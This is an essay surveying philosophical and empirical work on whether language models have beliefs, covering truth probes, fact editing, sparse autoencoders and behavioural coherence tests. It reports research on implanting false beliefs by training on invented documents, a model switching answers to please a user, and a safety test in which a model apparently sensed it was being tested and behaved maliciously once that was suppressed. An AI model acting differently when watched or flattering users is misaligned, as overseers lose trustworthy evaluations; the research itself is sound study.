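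On the last account, a state's meaning depends on its function. Suppose flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state meant whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that philosophers usually solve this problem by asking what the state is supposed to respond to, given the history of selection that produced it. In a language model, training could play the part of natural selection, because it favours weights that reduce errors. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that changes to the weights, unlike mutations, aren't random, but they don't think this difference matters.

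A state's function depends on which errors training reduces, and at first these are errors in predicting text. A state that helps the model continue a novel in which Mombasa is Kenya's capital reduces them just as effectively as one that helps it continue an encyclopedia, so its function may be to track what people write rather than where Kenya's government is. Millière and Buckner report Mollo and Millière's reply that later training on human preferences can give states the function of representing the world. People generally prefer true answers about capitals, at least when they can check. The reply is stronger for models that developers have trained to complete tasks with tools, because a program that relies on a false assumption about a file may crash, whatever people tend to write about such files.

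The network might represent that Nairobi is the capital without believing it, just as Sydney can represent a full fridge by imagining one. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether a believer must also tag claims as true or false and use the tags when deciding what to write. They also doubt that a model's representations guide its behaviour consistently enough across prompts for belief, so they are much more confident that models represent the world than that models believe things.

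A representationalist can still hope to find out whether a language model has beliefs, because researchers can read and change every number in a network, which they can't do with a brain. But experiments won't settle which account of representation is right, and there is no clear point at which a system meets the conditions well enough. Goldstein and Levinstein say that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some degree.

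### Behaviour that a belief would explain

Under Goldstein and Lederman's formula, an interpretationist only has to ask whether certain beliefs and desires would predict the chatbot's behavior well enough. The desires matter because the answer "Nairobi" is evidence of a belief only if the chatbot has some goal, such as giving correct answers.

One objection is that a system that only produces text can't do enough to have goals. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that we would readily attribute beliefs to a person who could act only by typing. They also cite a study by Mei and colleagues (2024) of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. GPT-4 asked for a smaller share as the responder after it had played the proposer. This suggests some sensitivity to the other player's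 position, though a few moves in a well-known game are weak evidence of a goal.

Agents, which are language models connected to tools such as web browsers and code editors, provide better evidence. Suppose a user asks one to book her a flight to the capital of Kenya. It searches for flights to Nairobi, finds that the first is full, and tries another airline. A belief that Nairobi is the capital, together with the goal of booking the flight, explains these steps. Coding agents also divide a large job into smaller ones, run tests and change their plans when a test fails.

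Goldstein and Levinstein still think the question is open. They point out that the user sets the agent's goals and that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Neither point seems decisive, since employees also work towards goals that others set, and people with severe amnesia still have beliefs. A more serious problem is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to find one set of goals that explains it.

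One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent. The instance that plays chess wants to win, and the instance that writes poems has no interest in chess. This would imply a huge number of short-lived believers, most of which agree about Nairobi because they share weights. Another reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes achieves it by saying things it doesn't believe. But if we can add a new motive whenever the answer changes, no behaviour could count against the belief.

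Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a rival explanation in which a language model may pass on meaning without having beliefs, much as a photocopier does. Nobody thinks a photocopier believes what it copies, but the word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy still refers to the poet. It does so even if the page blew into the machine by accident, because the copy has the right causal connection to something a person wrote.

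Models also write new sentences, so the explanation has to cover more than copying. A machine might take a human sentence and replace each name with another name from its data, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think that if the machine had happened to produce the same sentence by drawing each word at random, the words would have had meaning but the sentence would not. They argue that language models' new sentences inherit meaning too, because the models are sensitive enough to what makes human text understandable.

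This works well for "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya", since people have often written about Nairobi. It works less well when a model invents a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just made out of keyboard characters, because nobody has used the name for that thing before and the model can't have inherited the reference. If the model has beliefs and intentions, a simple explanation is that it meant to name the thing. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, such cases are evidence that models have beliefs. Jessica Pepp suggests that a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind might be enough to explain the reference. On either view, invented names are a better test of whether a model has these mental states than well-known names like "Nairobi".

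Interpretationists define belief in a way that doesn't require neurons, feelings or an evolutionary history. We still need evidence to tell whether a chatbot's behaviour is orderly enough to count it as a believer.

### Which of the usual dispositions does a chatbot have?

Dispositionalists ask a similar question, but they care about the whole pattern of what a believer is disposed to do, think and feel.

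| Someone who believes that Nairobi is the capital will typically | A current chatbot |
|---|---|
| say so when asked | does so in many wordings and languages |
| infer that Kenya's president works there | usually does so |
| correct someone who says "Mombasa" | often does so, but may give in if the user insists |
| travel there to visit the parliament | can't travel, but may be able to book a flight |
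| feel surprised to learn that it isn't the capital | can write that it is surprised |
| feel sure | can write that it is sure |

The lack of a body isn't very important, because someone who is completely paralysed can still believe that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. Surprise is more complicated. If a model gives "Mombasa" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after "The capital of Kenya is", and that word comes next, engineers can measure how unexpected it was as log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. But this measures how unexpected the word was in that text. In an essay by a pupil who has already put Cairo in Sudan, "Mombasa" might not be very unexpected, though a person who knew the capital would still think it was wrong.

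A dispositionalist who cares only about outward behaviour could probably accept that a chatbot believes a given proposition. Schwitzgebel's account also includes feelings, so a chatbot without them would only partly fit the profile of a believer. Experiments can't determine how much weight the missing dispositions should have.

Some philosophers, including George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson, have defended the view that representation itself depends on conscious experience. If so, a system without experiences couldn't believe anything, however well it answered questions. Sydney still believes there is beer in the fridge when she is in a dreamless sleep, which is a difficulty for this view. Its defenders can reply that a standing belief is a readiness to have conscious thoughts. Sydney keeps that readiness while she sleeps, so she can still count as a believer even if a machine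 that has never been conscious can't.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) think we can understand belief in less demanding terms than consciousness, so we should be quicker to attribute belief than consciousness. Anyone who disagrees would have to find out whether language models are conscious before deciding whether they have beliefs, and a chatbot's behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness.

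### Can a chatbot check what it says?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes a sceptical argument that doesn't depend on consciousness or on any one theory of belief. He says that when we ask a bare language model who first walked on the Moon, we are asking which words are likely to come next in the sort of text people write. "Neil Armstrong" answers that question well, just as "little star" is a good continuation of "Twinkle twinkle". Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that she "knows that twinkle twinkle little". Similarly, knowing that "Nairobi" tends to follow "the capital of Kenya is" differs from knowing that Nairobi is the capital.

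He thinks a whole chatbot is at least the right kind of thing to have beliefs, but that the simple ones of 2022 had none. In his view, a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from it. If someone challenges Sydney's flatmate about Nairobi, the flatmate can look at a map, ask a Kenyan or try to argue the point, whereas a simple chatbot could not check its words against anything outside itself.

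The flatmate has never seen Nairobi either, but that isn't enough to answer the objection. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the world affects a model indirectly, because things cause people to write texts and those texts shape the weights. This connects the model to Nairobi, but it is also insufficient, because an encyclopedia has a similar connection and can't check anything.

Helton's view that a believer must be able to revise her beliefs raises a related problem, since a model's weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still respond to what is in its context. If a user pastes in a credible report that Kenya has moved its government to Nakuru, the model may answer "Nakuru" for the rest of the conversation. They compare the weights to standing beliefs and the activations to occurrent ones, so even if Helton is right, the model could have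 occurrent beliefs without standing ones. That combination would be strange, because a person's occurrent beliefs are often standing beliefs that have come to mind.

Access to tools weakens the objection further. In 2022 Shanahan allowed that talk of belief would be more compelling for a system that regularly consulted outside sources and corrected itself. He was more doubtful about most models that could process images, since a model might say "dog" because it had detected a kennel. Current agents are much closer to the self-correcting system he described. An agent can search for a capital it is unsure about and compare several sources, or run a program it has misunderstood and get an error message. The message is more text, but it depends on how the program behaves rather than on how people usually continue a sentence. The correction typically doesn't change the model's weights, though,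 so the next instance may make the same mistake.

In a 2023 paper, Shanahan and two colleagues compared a chatbot to someone playing a role. On this view, a model playing a knowledgeable assistant says "Nairobi" when asked for Kenya's capital, and the same model could say "Mombasa" if it were playing an ignorant one. Actors also have beliefs of their own, so the comparison leaves open whether the model has any.

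Tools can't provide the shared life in which people learn to talk, and Shanahan thinks our talk of belief belongs to that life. Here he is recommending how to use a word more than claiming that an ability is missing, and he is open about that. When he asks whether a system "really" has beliefs, he means whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about the system.

### Could the answer be meaningless?

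Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words mean something only if someone produces them with the right intentions, that language models can't have these intentions, and that their outputs therefore mean nothing. If so, the chatbot that produces "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" hasn't said anything, true or false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous words to argue that meaning depends on what the speaker intends. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, takes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." What she said seems false, even though everyone else can see that the sentence would be true if "bat" meant a baseball bat. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else in another language. On their view, Sita doesn't have to think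 about her intention, as long as her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

They argue that models lack even this much. A model receives text as numbered pieces that often aren't whole words, and they add that "bat" gets the same list of numbers whatever it means. That is true of the first list, but as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the network then adjusts the list at every layer according to the surrounding text. The numbers for "capital" in "the capital of Kenya" soon differ from those in "the company raised capital". This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that a model can't tell the meanings apart, though it doesn't show that the model has intentions.

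In their most interesting argument, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine people whose language has the same sentences as English but completely different meanings, and who wrote exactly the same texts. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning. But if meaning depends partly on a system's surroundings, two systems can be identical inside and still mean different things, as with Sydney and her perfect copy.

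This is why some philosophers think a model can borrow the meanings of its words from the people who wrote its training data. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and a false one, but can still refer to him when she repeats it. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it, which for "Nairobi" would be the city. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this view, a model telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score might be referring to a famous boxer of the same name. Following Saul Kripke, they also think Lucy refers to Peano only if she intends to use the name as others do, so she would not be talking about the mathematician if she used "Peano" as a name for her pet aardvark.

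Even if they are right about meaning, it doesn't follow that models have no beliefs. Someone can read French aloud without understanding a word of it and still have beliefs. One of their premises is also that models lack the relevant beliefs and intentions, so anyone who thinks models have them will reject the argument.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Training a language model to predict the next word doesn't show that it can't believe anything. People often argue that it does, and Millière and Buckner call this way of arguing the "redescription fallacy". This reasoning leaves out the training that comes after the model has learned to predict text, and it treats what a system was trained to do as a full description of what it does. Predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a logic problem. Similarly, natural selection favoured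 people who had surviving children, but people do many other things, including logic.

According to Grzankowski and colleagues, the argument works only if the explanation in terms of prediction is better than the one in terms of belief and competes with it, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. Often the two don't compete. A neuroscientist's account of how Sydney's muscles moved doesn't show that she had no belief about the beer. A sceptic who thinks a model can't have beliefs because it multiplies numbers has to explain why Sydney can have them when her brain works by firing neurons.

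If we suppose that the chatbot believes Nairobi is the capital, we can predict that it will correct the pupil's essay and search for the right flight, and we can test both predictions. "It only predicts the next word" is not obviously a better explanation, because it could have explained the answer "Mombasa" just as well.

Felt conviction is an exception. If a chatbot writes "I feel quite certain that it's Nairobi", its training on text by people who described their feelings can explain why. This explanation does seem to compete with the claim that the chatbot feels certain, because the training would have produced the same words without the feeling. So the argument from prediction is much stronger against felt conviction than against belief.

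Cappelen and Dever defend AI beliefs more boldly in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, they argue directly from models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that models have beliefs and desires, without having to choose a theory of belief. But the argument works only if we take "answer" literally, and Shanahan could reply that the word is convenient shorthand, like saying that a phone thinks it's in the car park. Grzankowski and colleagues are more cautious. They think our habit of attributing beliefs to chatbots gives us some reason to do so, but that evidence could outweigh it.

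Mistakes are the obvious source of such evidence, but they can mislead. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", partly because they may receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry". This is closer to a problem of perception than of reasoning. People also make careless mistakes about things they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah. So one wrong answer about Kenya wouldn't show that the chatbot had never believed that Nairobi was the capital.

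How much a language model's mistakes matter also depends on how strictly we define belief. People tend to feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of belief, a chatbot that never feels discomfort has no beliefs, even if it answers every question about Kenya correctly. If belief requires only that a system make simple assertions or adapt its choices to the situation, some chess computers have beliefs too.

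## What has been found inside language models that resembles belief?

Since about 2022, researchers looking for the kind of internal state that a representationalist would count as a belief have mostly used probes. A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that predicts a property of the text from some of the model's activations. A truth probe uses only these activations to predict whether a sentence is true.

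### How a truth probe works

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) started with 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They fed each one to a language model and recorded the activations at the full stop, where the network can have gathered information from the whole sentence. One of the models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers, each of which produces a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a probe for each layer on 1,116 of the statements and tested it on the other 478.

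Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. The probe first subtracts the average, which here is (3, 2.5), then multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results.

| Statement | Activations | Minus the average | Score with weights 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (5, 2) | (2, −0.5) | 2 |
| Nairobi is in Kenya. | (4, 3) | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| Paris is in Kenya. | (1, 2) | (−2, −0.5) | −2 |
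| Nairobi is in France. | (2, 3) | (−1, 0.5) | −1 |

Training searches for weights that give true statements positive scores and false ones negative scores. Weights of 1 and 0 do this, because the first number rises with truth and the second depends only on which city the sentence is about. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. If "Tokyo is in Japan" produces (4.5, 1), its score is 1.5 and the probe gives it a probability of 0.82, although Tokyo wasn't in the training set. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

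Researchers usually measure a probe's success by how often it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. This figure, the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that always scores the false statement higher.

A high score shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Researchers have to test that separately by changing the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If we pushed its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it started recommending the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model was relying on what we changed.

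### Why the early probes failed

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction by training a probe on unlabelled statements, using the constraint that a statement and its negation should get opposite readings. The following year Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements labelled true or false and reported high accuracy.

Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. Burns's method also failed on negations. A probe might do well on simple sentences by detecting that Paris and France are associated, but the same association is present in "Paris is not in France". Consistency doesn't solve the problem either,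 because properties other than truth also behave consistently, so a probe could be detecting what most Westerners believe.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned this conclusion, suggesting that success with negations depends more on the language model than on the probe. It compared models ranging from Llama 2 7B to the much more capable Llama 3.1 70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to exam and trivia questions.

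Poulis and colleagues showed that a probe's results also depend on which layer it reads. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements scored almost 0 on negated ones, so they had clearly learned a feature that "not" reverses. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both. A researcher who reads activations from too early a layer can therefore mistake another feature of the sentence for its truth.

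Truth directions can also survive further training. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a direction found in Qwen3-32B and applied unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. It was very good at ranking 200 new statements, scoring between 0.94 and 1.00, but could still be unreliable about individual ones. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1 per cent of cases, it typically caught only half of the statements it was supposed to catch.

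### Four standards for something belief-like

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A good recent test case for these standards is *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), in which Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor").

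Accuracy requires the probe to be right about most things that the model ought to know. Ying and colleagues report scores above 0.95 for probes tested on new statements of the kind they were trained on. These scores are impressive, but researchers can only run the test on claims that nobody disputes. They can't use it to check whether a probe correctly classifies the claim that Keynesian economics is broadly correct. Most undisputed truths are also easy to verify online, so a probe that detected ease of verification instead of truth could also pass.

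Coherence requires a probe's readings to be consistent with one another. If it reads "Paris is in France" as true, it should read "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give paraphrases the same reading. The best evidence on this comes from Poulis and colleagues. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, their probe for simple statements also worked on negations and on statements that joined two facts with "and". It did badly on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these scored 0.82, so the activations contained relevant information, but along a different direction. Probes trained on one-step sums similarly did worse on sums with two or three steps. The researchers tested only small models and didn't look at the models' own answers, so it is unclear how many of the hardest problems the models could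 solve.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee coherence, because it measures only ranking. A probe that gave every true statement a probability of 0.9 and every false one 0.3 would have a perfect AUROC. But its probabilities for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" would add up to 1.2, and someone who bought bets on both at those prices would be sure to lose money, as Sydney was with her two tickets.

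Uniformity requires the same representation to work across different subjects. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked on the others, but their probes failed on two sets of lies, scoring about 0.55.

In one of these sets, the researchers first asked the model maths and science questions. They then asked again, posing as a user who claimed, for instance, to have a PhD in mathematics and said which answer he believed. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. But it may not have been one. Sydney might change her mind about a proof if a mathematician disagreed with her, and her new answer wouldn't be a lie.

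The result on the other set is harder to explain away. The researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against its instructions, and they labeled true statements as lies. A probe that tracked truth should have got the labels backwards and scored close to 0, while one that tracked honesty in the researchers' sense should have scored close to 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes weren't reliably tracking either.

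A probe trained on all the data together did well in every case tested. So Llama does have a direction that separates truth from falsehood across those cases, but a probe trained only on ordinary facts would not have found it. The paper suggests that truth directions range from narrow to broad.

The criterion of use requires that the representation affect what the model writes. Ying and colleagues tested this in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions, each paired with one right and one wrong answer. They shifted the model's activations along various directions and measured how the odds of the right answer changed. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised those odds by about 5 per cent on average. The general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent, and the direction specific to switching to the user's answer lowered them even more. The effects were modest and mostly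 left the same answer more likely.

The direction that worked for every kind of statement made the model's answers slightly worse, which is some evidence against a single belief box. Ying and colleagues suggest that this general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. Their questions were all factual, which probably favoured the directions for factual truth. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth piecemeal like this. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation that marked them as beliefs.

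### Changing one fact

If a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it should be possible to find that fact and change it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues tried this with GPT-J in 2022. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answered "Paris". They put the original activations back a few at a time to see which ones restored the answer. Apart from the activations just before the output, the most important ones were in a middle layer. The researchers adjusted that layer's weights until the model answered "Rome".

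It is hard to change one fact without changing everything else. The two-weight network that answered questions about beer and milk could do it because the changes to its weights cancelled out for milk. AlphaEdit, a newer editing method, applies the same idea to a large model. It looks for a change to the weights that alters the target fact but cancels out for facts that should stay the same.

The edit affected more than one sentence, since GPT-J also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. But given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who really believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would presumably make the connection in both directions. Chalmers adds that such edits seem to depend on words more than concepts, since "cheese" and "fromage" are handled quite separately.

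It is also unclear which of its other beliefs a model should give up after a successful edit, because the new fact alone doesn't determine this. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, perhaps the French never built it, or perhaps they built it and then moved it.

### How deeply can a model believe an implanted fact?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, got round this by describing, for each false claim, a world in which it was true. They had an AI write documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They put a special marker on each document and trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of them mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

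They tested 24 false claims of four kinds, which ranged from plausible to absurd:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| An event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
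| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For comparison, they also used AlphaEdit and a written prompt, choosing the most convincing of 20 prompts for each claim.

Researchers trained a language model on false claims, then tested whether it would use them in other tasks, defend them under pressure, and represent them internally as it represents things it already knew. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model would use this claim, the researchers asked it to program a smart oven and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how hot their ovens get. To put it under pressure, they told it that its training had included something false and that it should say what it actually believed. They also had another AI argue against the claim over four turns.

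AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often changing one consequence of a claim and leaving others unchanged. The prompts worked well in other tasks, but the model often abandoned the claims when challenged. Training on documents had the most lasting effect. The model used most of the claims in distant tasks and defended them in debate, although it gave up some of the absurd ones. A Claude model judged whether the answers fitted the true or the false version of each claim. The researchers left out ambiguous answers, which may make the tested model look more decided than it was.

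In another experiment, the researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before it answers. More reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs. In one case, the model's reasoning described baking at 350°F as common advice but still arrived at 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes trained on ordinary facts, which usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. This happened whether the claims were implanted by prompting or by training on documents, even though the model often dropped the prompted claims when challenged. An ordinary truth probe therefore can't distinguish a claim the model believes from one it is only going along with temporarily.

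For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes to pick out the false ones, and tested the probes on claims they hadn't been trained on. The probes caught most of the false claims. But when the claims had been implanted by training the model on invented documents, the probes missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers point out that catching a claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that.

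### Are the implanted beliefs separate?

The fact that a developer can add a false belief about cakes to a model is weak evidence that the belief is a separate item, as propositional modularity requires, because the researchers added a detailed story, told across 40,000 documents. AlphaEdit, the method that came closest to changing one item at a time, worked worst. A model trained to believe in the inverse cube law also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

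A belief can have wide effects and still be separate, though. A belief's functional role includes its effects on inference, so a belief about gravity should affect what someone thinks about planets. A more revealing test would be whether a new belief changed a model's other beliefs about physics that had no logical connection to it. If it didn't, the new belief could be separate in its effects even if it was spread over many weights.

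The gravity example also suggests fragmentation. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong. So the old belief seems to have survived alongside the new one, and the kind of question determined which one the model used. Lewis described a similar split in his beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway, but he corrected them as soon as he put them together.

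### From active concepts to thoughts

Some researchers study what is active in a model without deciding in advance what to look for. One method trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at any time. In 2024, Anthropic applied this method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet, using about 34 million features. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when researchers amplified that feature, Claude talked about the bridge constantly.

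Chalmers argues that finding active concepts isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know which, we still don't know whether the model has it as a goal, expects someone else to do it, or is supposing it for the sake of argument. He therefore recommends what he calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions.

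"Sydney admires her flatmate" and "Sydney's flatmate admires her" involve the same concepts, so a network also has to represent who does what. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on detecting this in 2024. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name a model had connected with which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." But the researchers had to specify the types of concept in advance, and the method does not cover goals.

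Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would list an AI's propositional attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might record that the program wants to win, judges with a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and therefore wants to make that move. Ideally the log would also show the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

No thought log could be complete, because a system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. Sydney's beliefs about the planets raised the same problem. Chalmers suggests logging only the most important attitudes, or only the occurrent ones (those active at the time). A thought log would also have to find propositions that nobody had thought to look for, whereas an ordinary probe needs statements that researchers have already labelled. The reasoning that many models now write out before they answer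 has the advantage of being in plain English, but it often leaves things out or gives the wrong reasons for an answer.

Chalmers wants a thought log to include "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a model to think in sentences. A mouse's map-like representation of where things are qualifies, because a map can be true or false. He also counts a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. This broad definition makes it easier to start work on thought logging, but finding such attitudes in a language model doesn't by itself show that it believes anything in the ordinary sense.

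### What a model is ready to say

If a model has occurrent beliefs, they should be active while it works and affect both its output and its reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated how a small change to the activations in a given layer would affect the model's chance of producing each word, immediately or later, and averaged this effect over 1,000 pieces of text. With these averages, they can take the activations at any moment and list the words the model is most ready to produce, even if it never produces them.

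For example, they asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "Soccer" was prominent on the list. When they replaced its representation with the one for "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In other tests, they split a concept's representation into the part their method detects and the rest. Swapping the detected part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. Yet the detected part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the representation.

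These representations do more than prepare the next word. When the researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared on the list in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones, partway through the word "crookedly". The model can also use information that isn't on the list. When it had to continue a passage set in the past, it chose a suitable word although "past" was not listed. When the researchers asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. Sydney similarly uses the past tense correctly without thinking about grammar, and can name the tense if someone asks.

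This looks like the difference between an active thought and information that merely influences behaviour. An occurrent belief would be an active thought, but not every active thought is a belief. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which summarises the research, compares these representations to an image that pops into someone's head or a plan about where to go shopping. Those aren't beliefs, and neither is thinking of a sport because someone asked.

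The best candidates for occurrent beliefs come from safety tests in which words like "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the list, though the model had not written them. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it hadn't before. Until then, it seems to have been acting on something like the belief that the situation wasn't real. But the method mostly finds single words, so it faces Chalmers's problem about "kill" and "humans". The word "fake" could appear because the model has concluded that it is in a test, is wondering whether it is, or has decided that it isn't.

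## Do language models behave as if they had stable beliefs?

An interpretationist needs to know only whether attributing beliefs to a model would predict what it does, not what the word "fake" was doing inside Claude. Smolin and Wilder designed an experiment to test this. In a blog post, Wilder calls the property that matters "behavioral coherence". He thinks we can't really describe an agent as having beliefs if we can learn nothing from its response to one situation about its response to another.

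### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave language models cases in which the model couldn't be sure whether something was true or false. They collected 16 answers for each case, each to a different prompt. They reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief about a case, a single number representing it should predict all 16 answers.

They used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second was Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out which of the others are secretly werewolves. The model saw what one player knew partway through a game and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read about two versions of a social science experiment and judged whether the average result was higher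 in the first version.

One of the patients is a 70-year-old man who reports no high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. In three of the 16 prompts, the model has to estimate how likely he is to have kidney disease, first by giving a probability, then by choosing one of five ranges, and then by choosing a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it has to make a decision. One of these is simply whether to screen him, and the other 12 form four sets of three, with each set presenting the same choice in three ways. The table works through one set for a model that estimates his chance of being ill at 40 per cent and for one that estimates it at 25 per cent.

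| Prompt | At 40 per cent | At 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen him if the probability is at least 33.3 per cent | Screen | Don't screen |
| Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one | Not screening costs 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 and screening costs 0.60 × 1 = 0.60, so screen | Not screening costs 0.50 and screening costs 0.75, so don't |
| A bet wins 2 points if he is ill and loses 1 if he isn't | 0.40 × 2 − 0.60 × 1 = +0.20, so accept | 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so decline |

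Someone who cares only about the average result should change her answer at a probability of one third in all three versions. The versions in each of the other sets also share a threshold, which is 20, 10 or 5 per cent depending on the set.

Let z be the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill. For each decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

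Here aⱼ = 1 means that the model screens the patient or accepts the bet, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Each prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for every patient. Together they determine the tipping point, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to answer either way, and β determines how sharply its answers change there. If the tipping point is one third and z is 0.40, the model screens the patient 57 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 76 per cent of the time when β is 4.

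The formula requires that a higher z make screening more likely in every version. Without some such restriction, the test would be far too easy, because a number with enough decimal places could encode any 16 answers. The formula also treats the 16 answers as independent once z is fixed, so one number should predict them less well if something besides a degree of belief links them.

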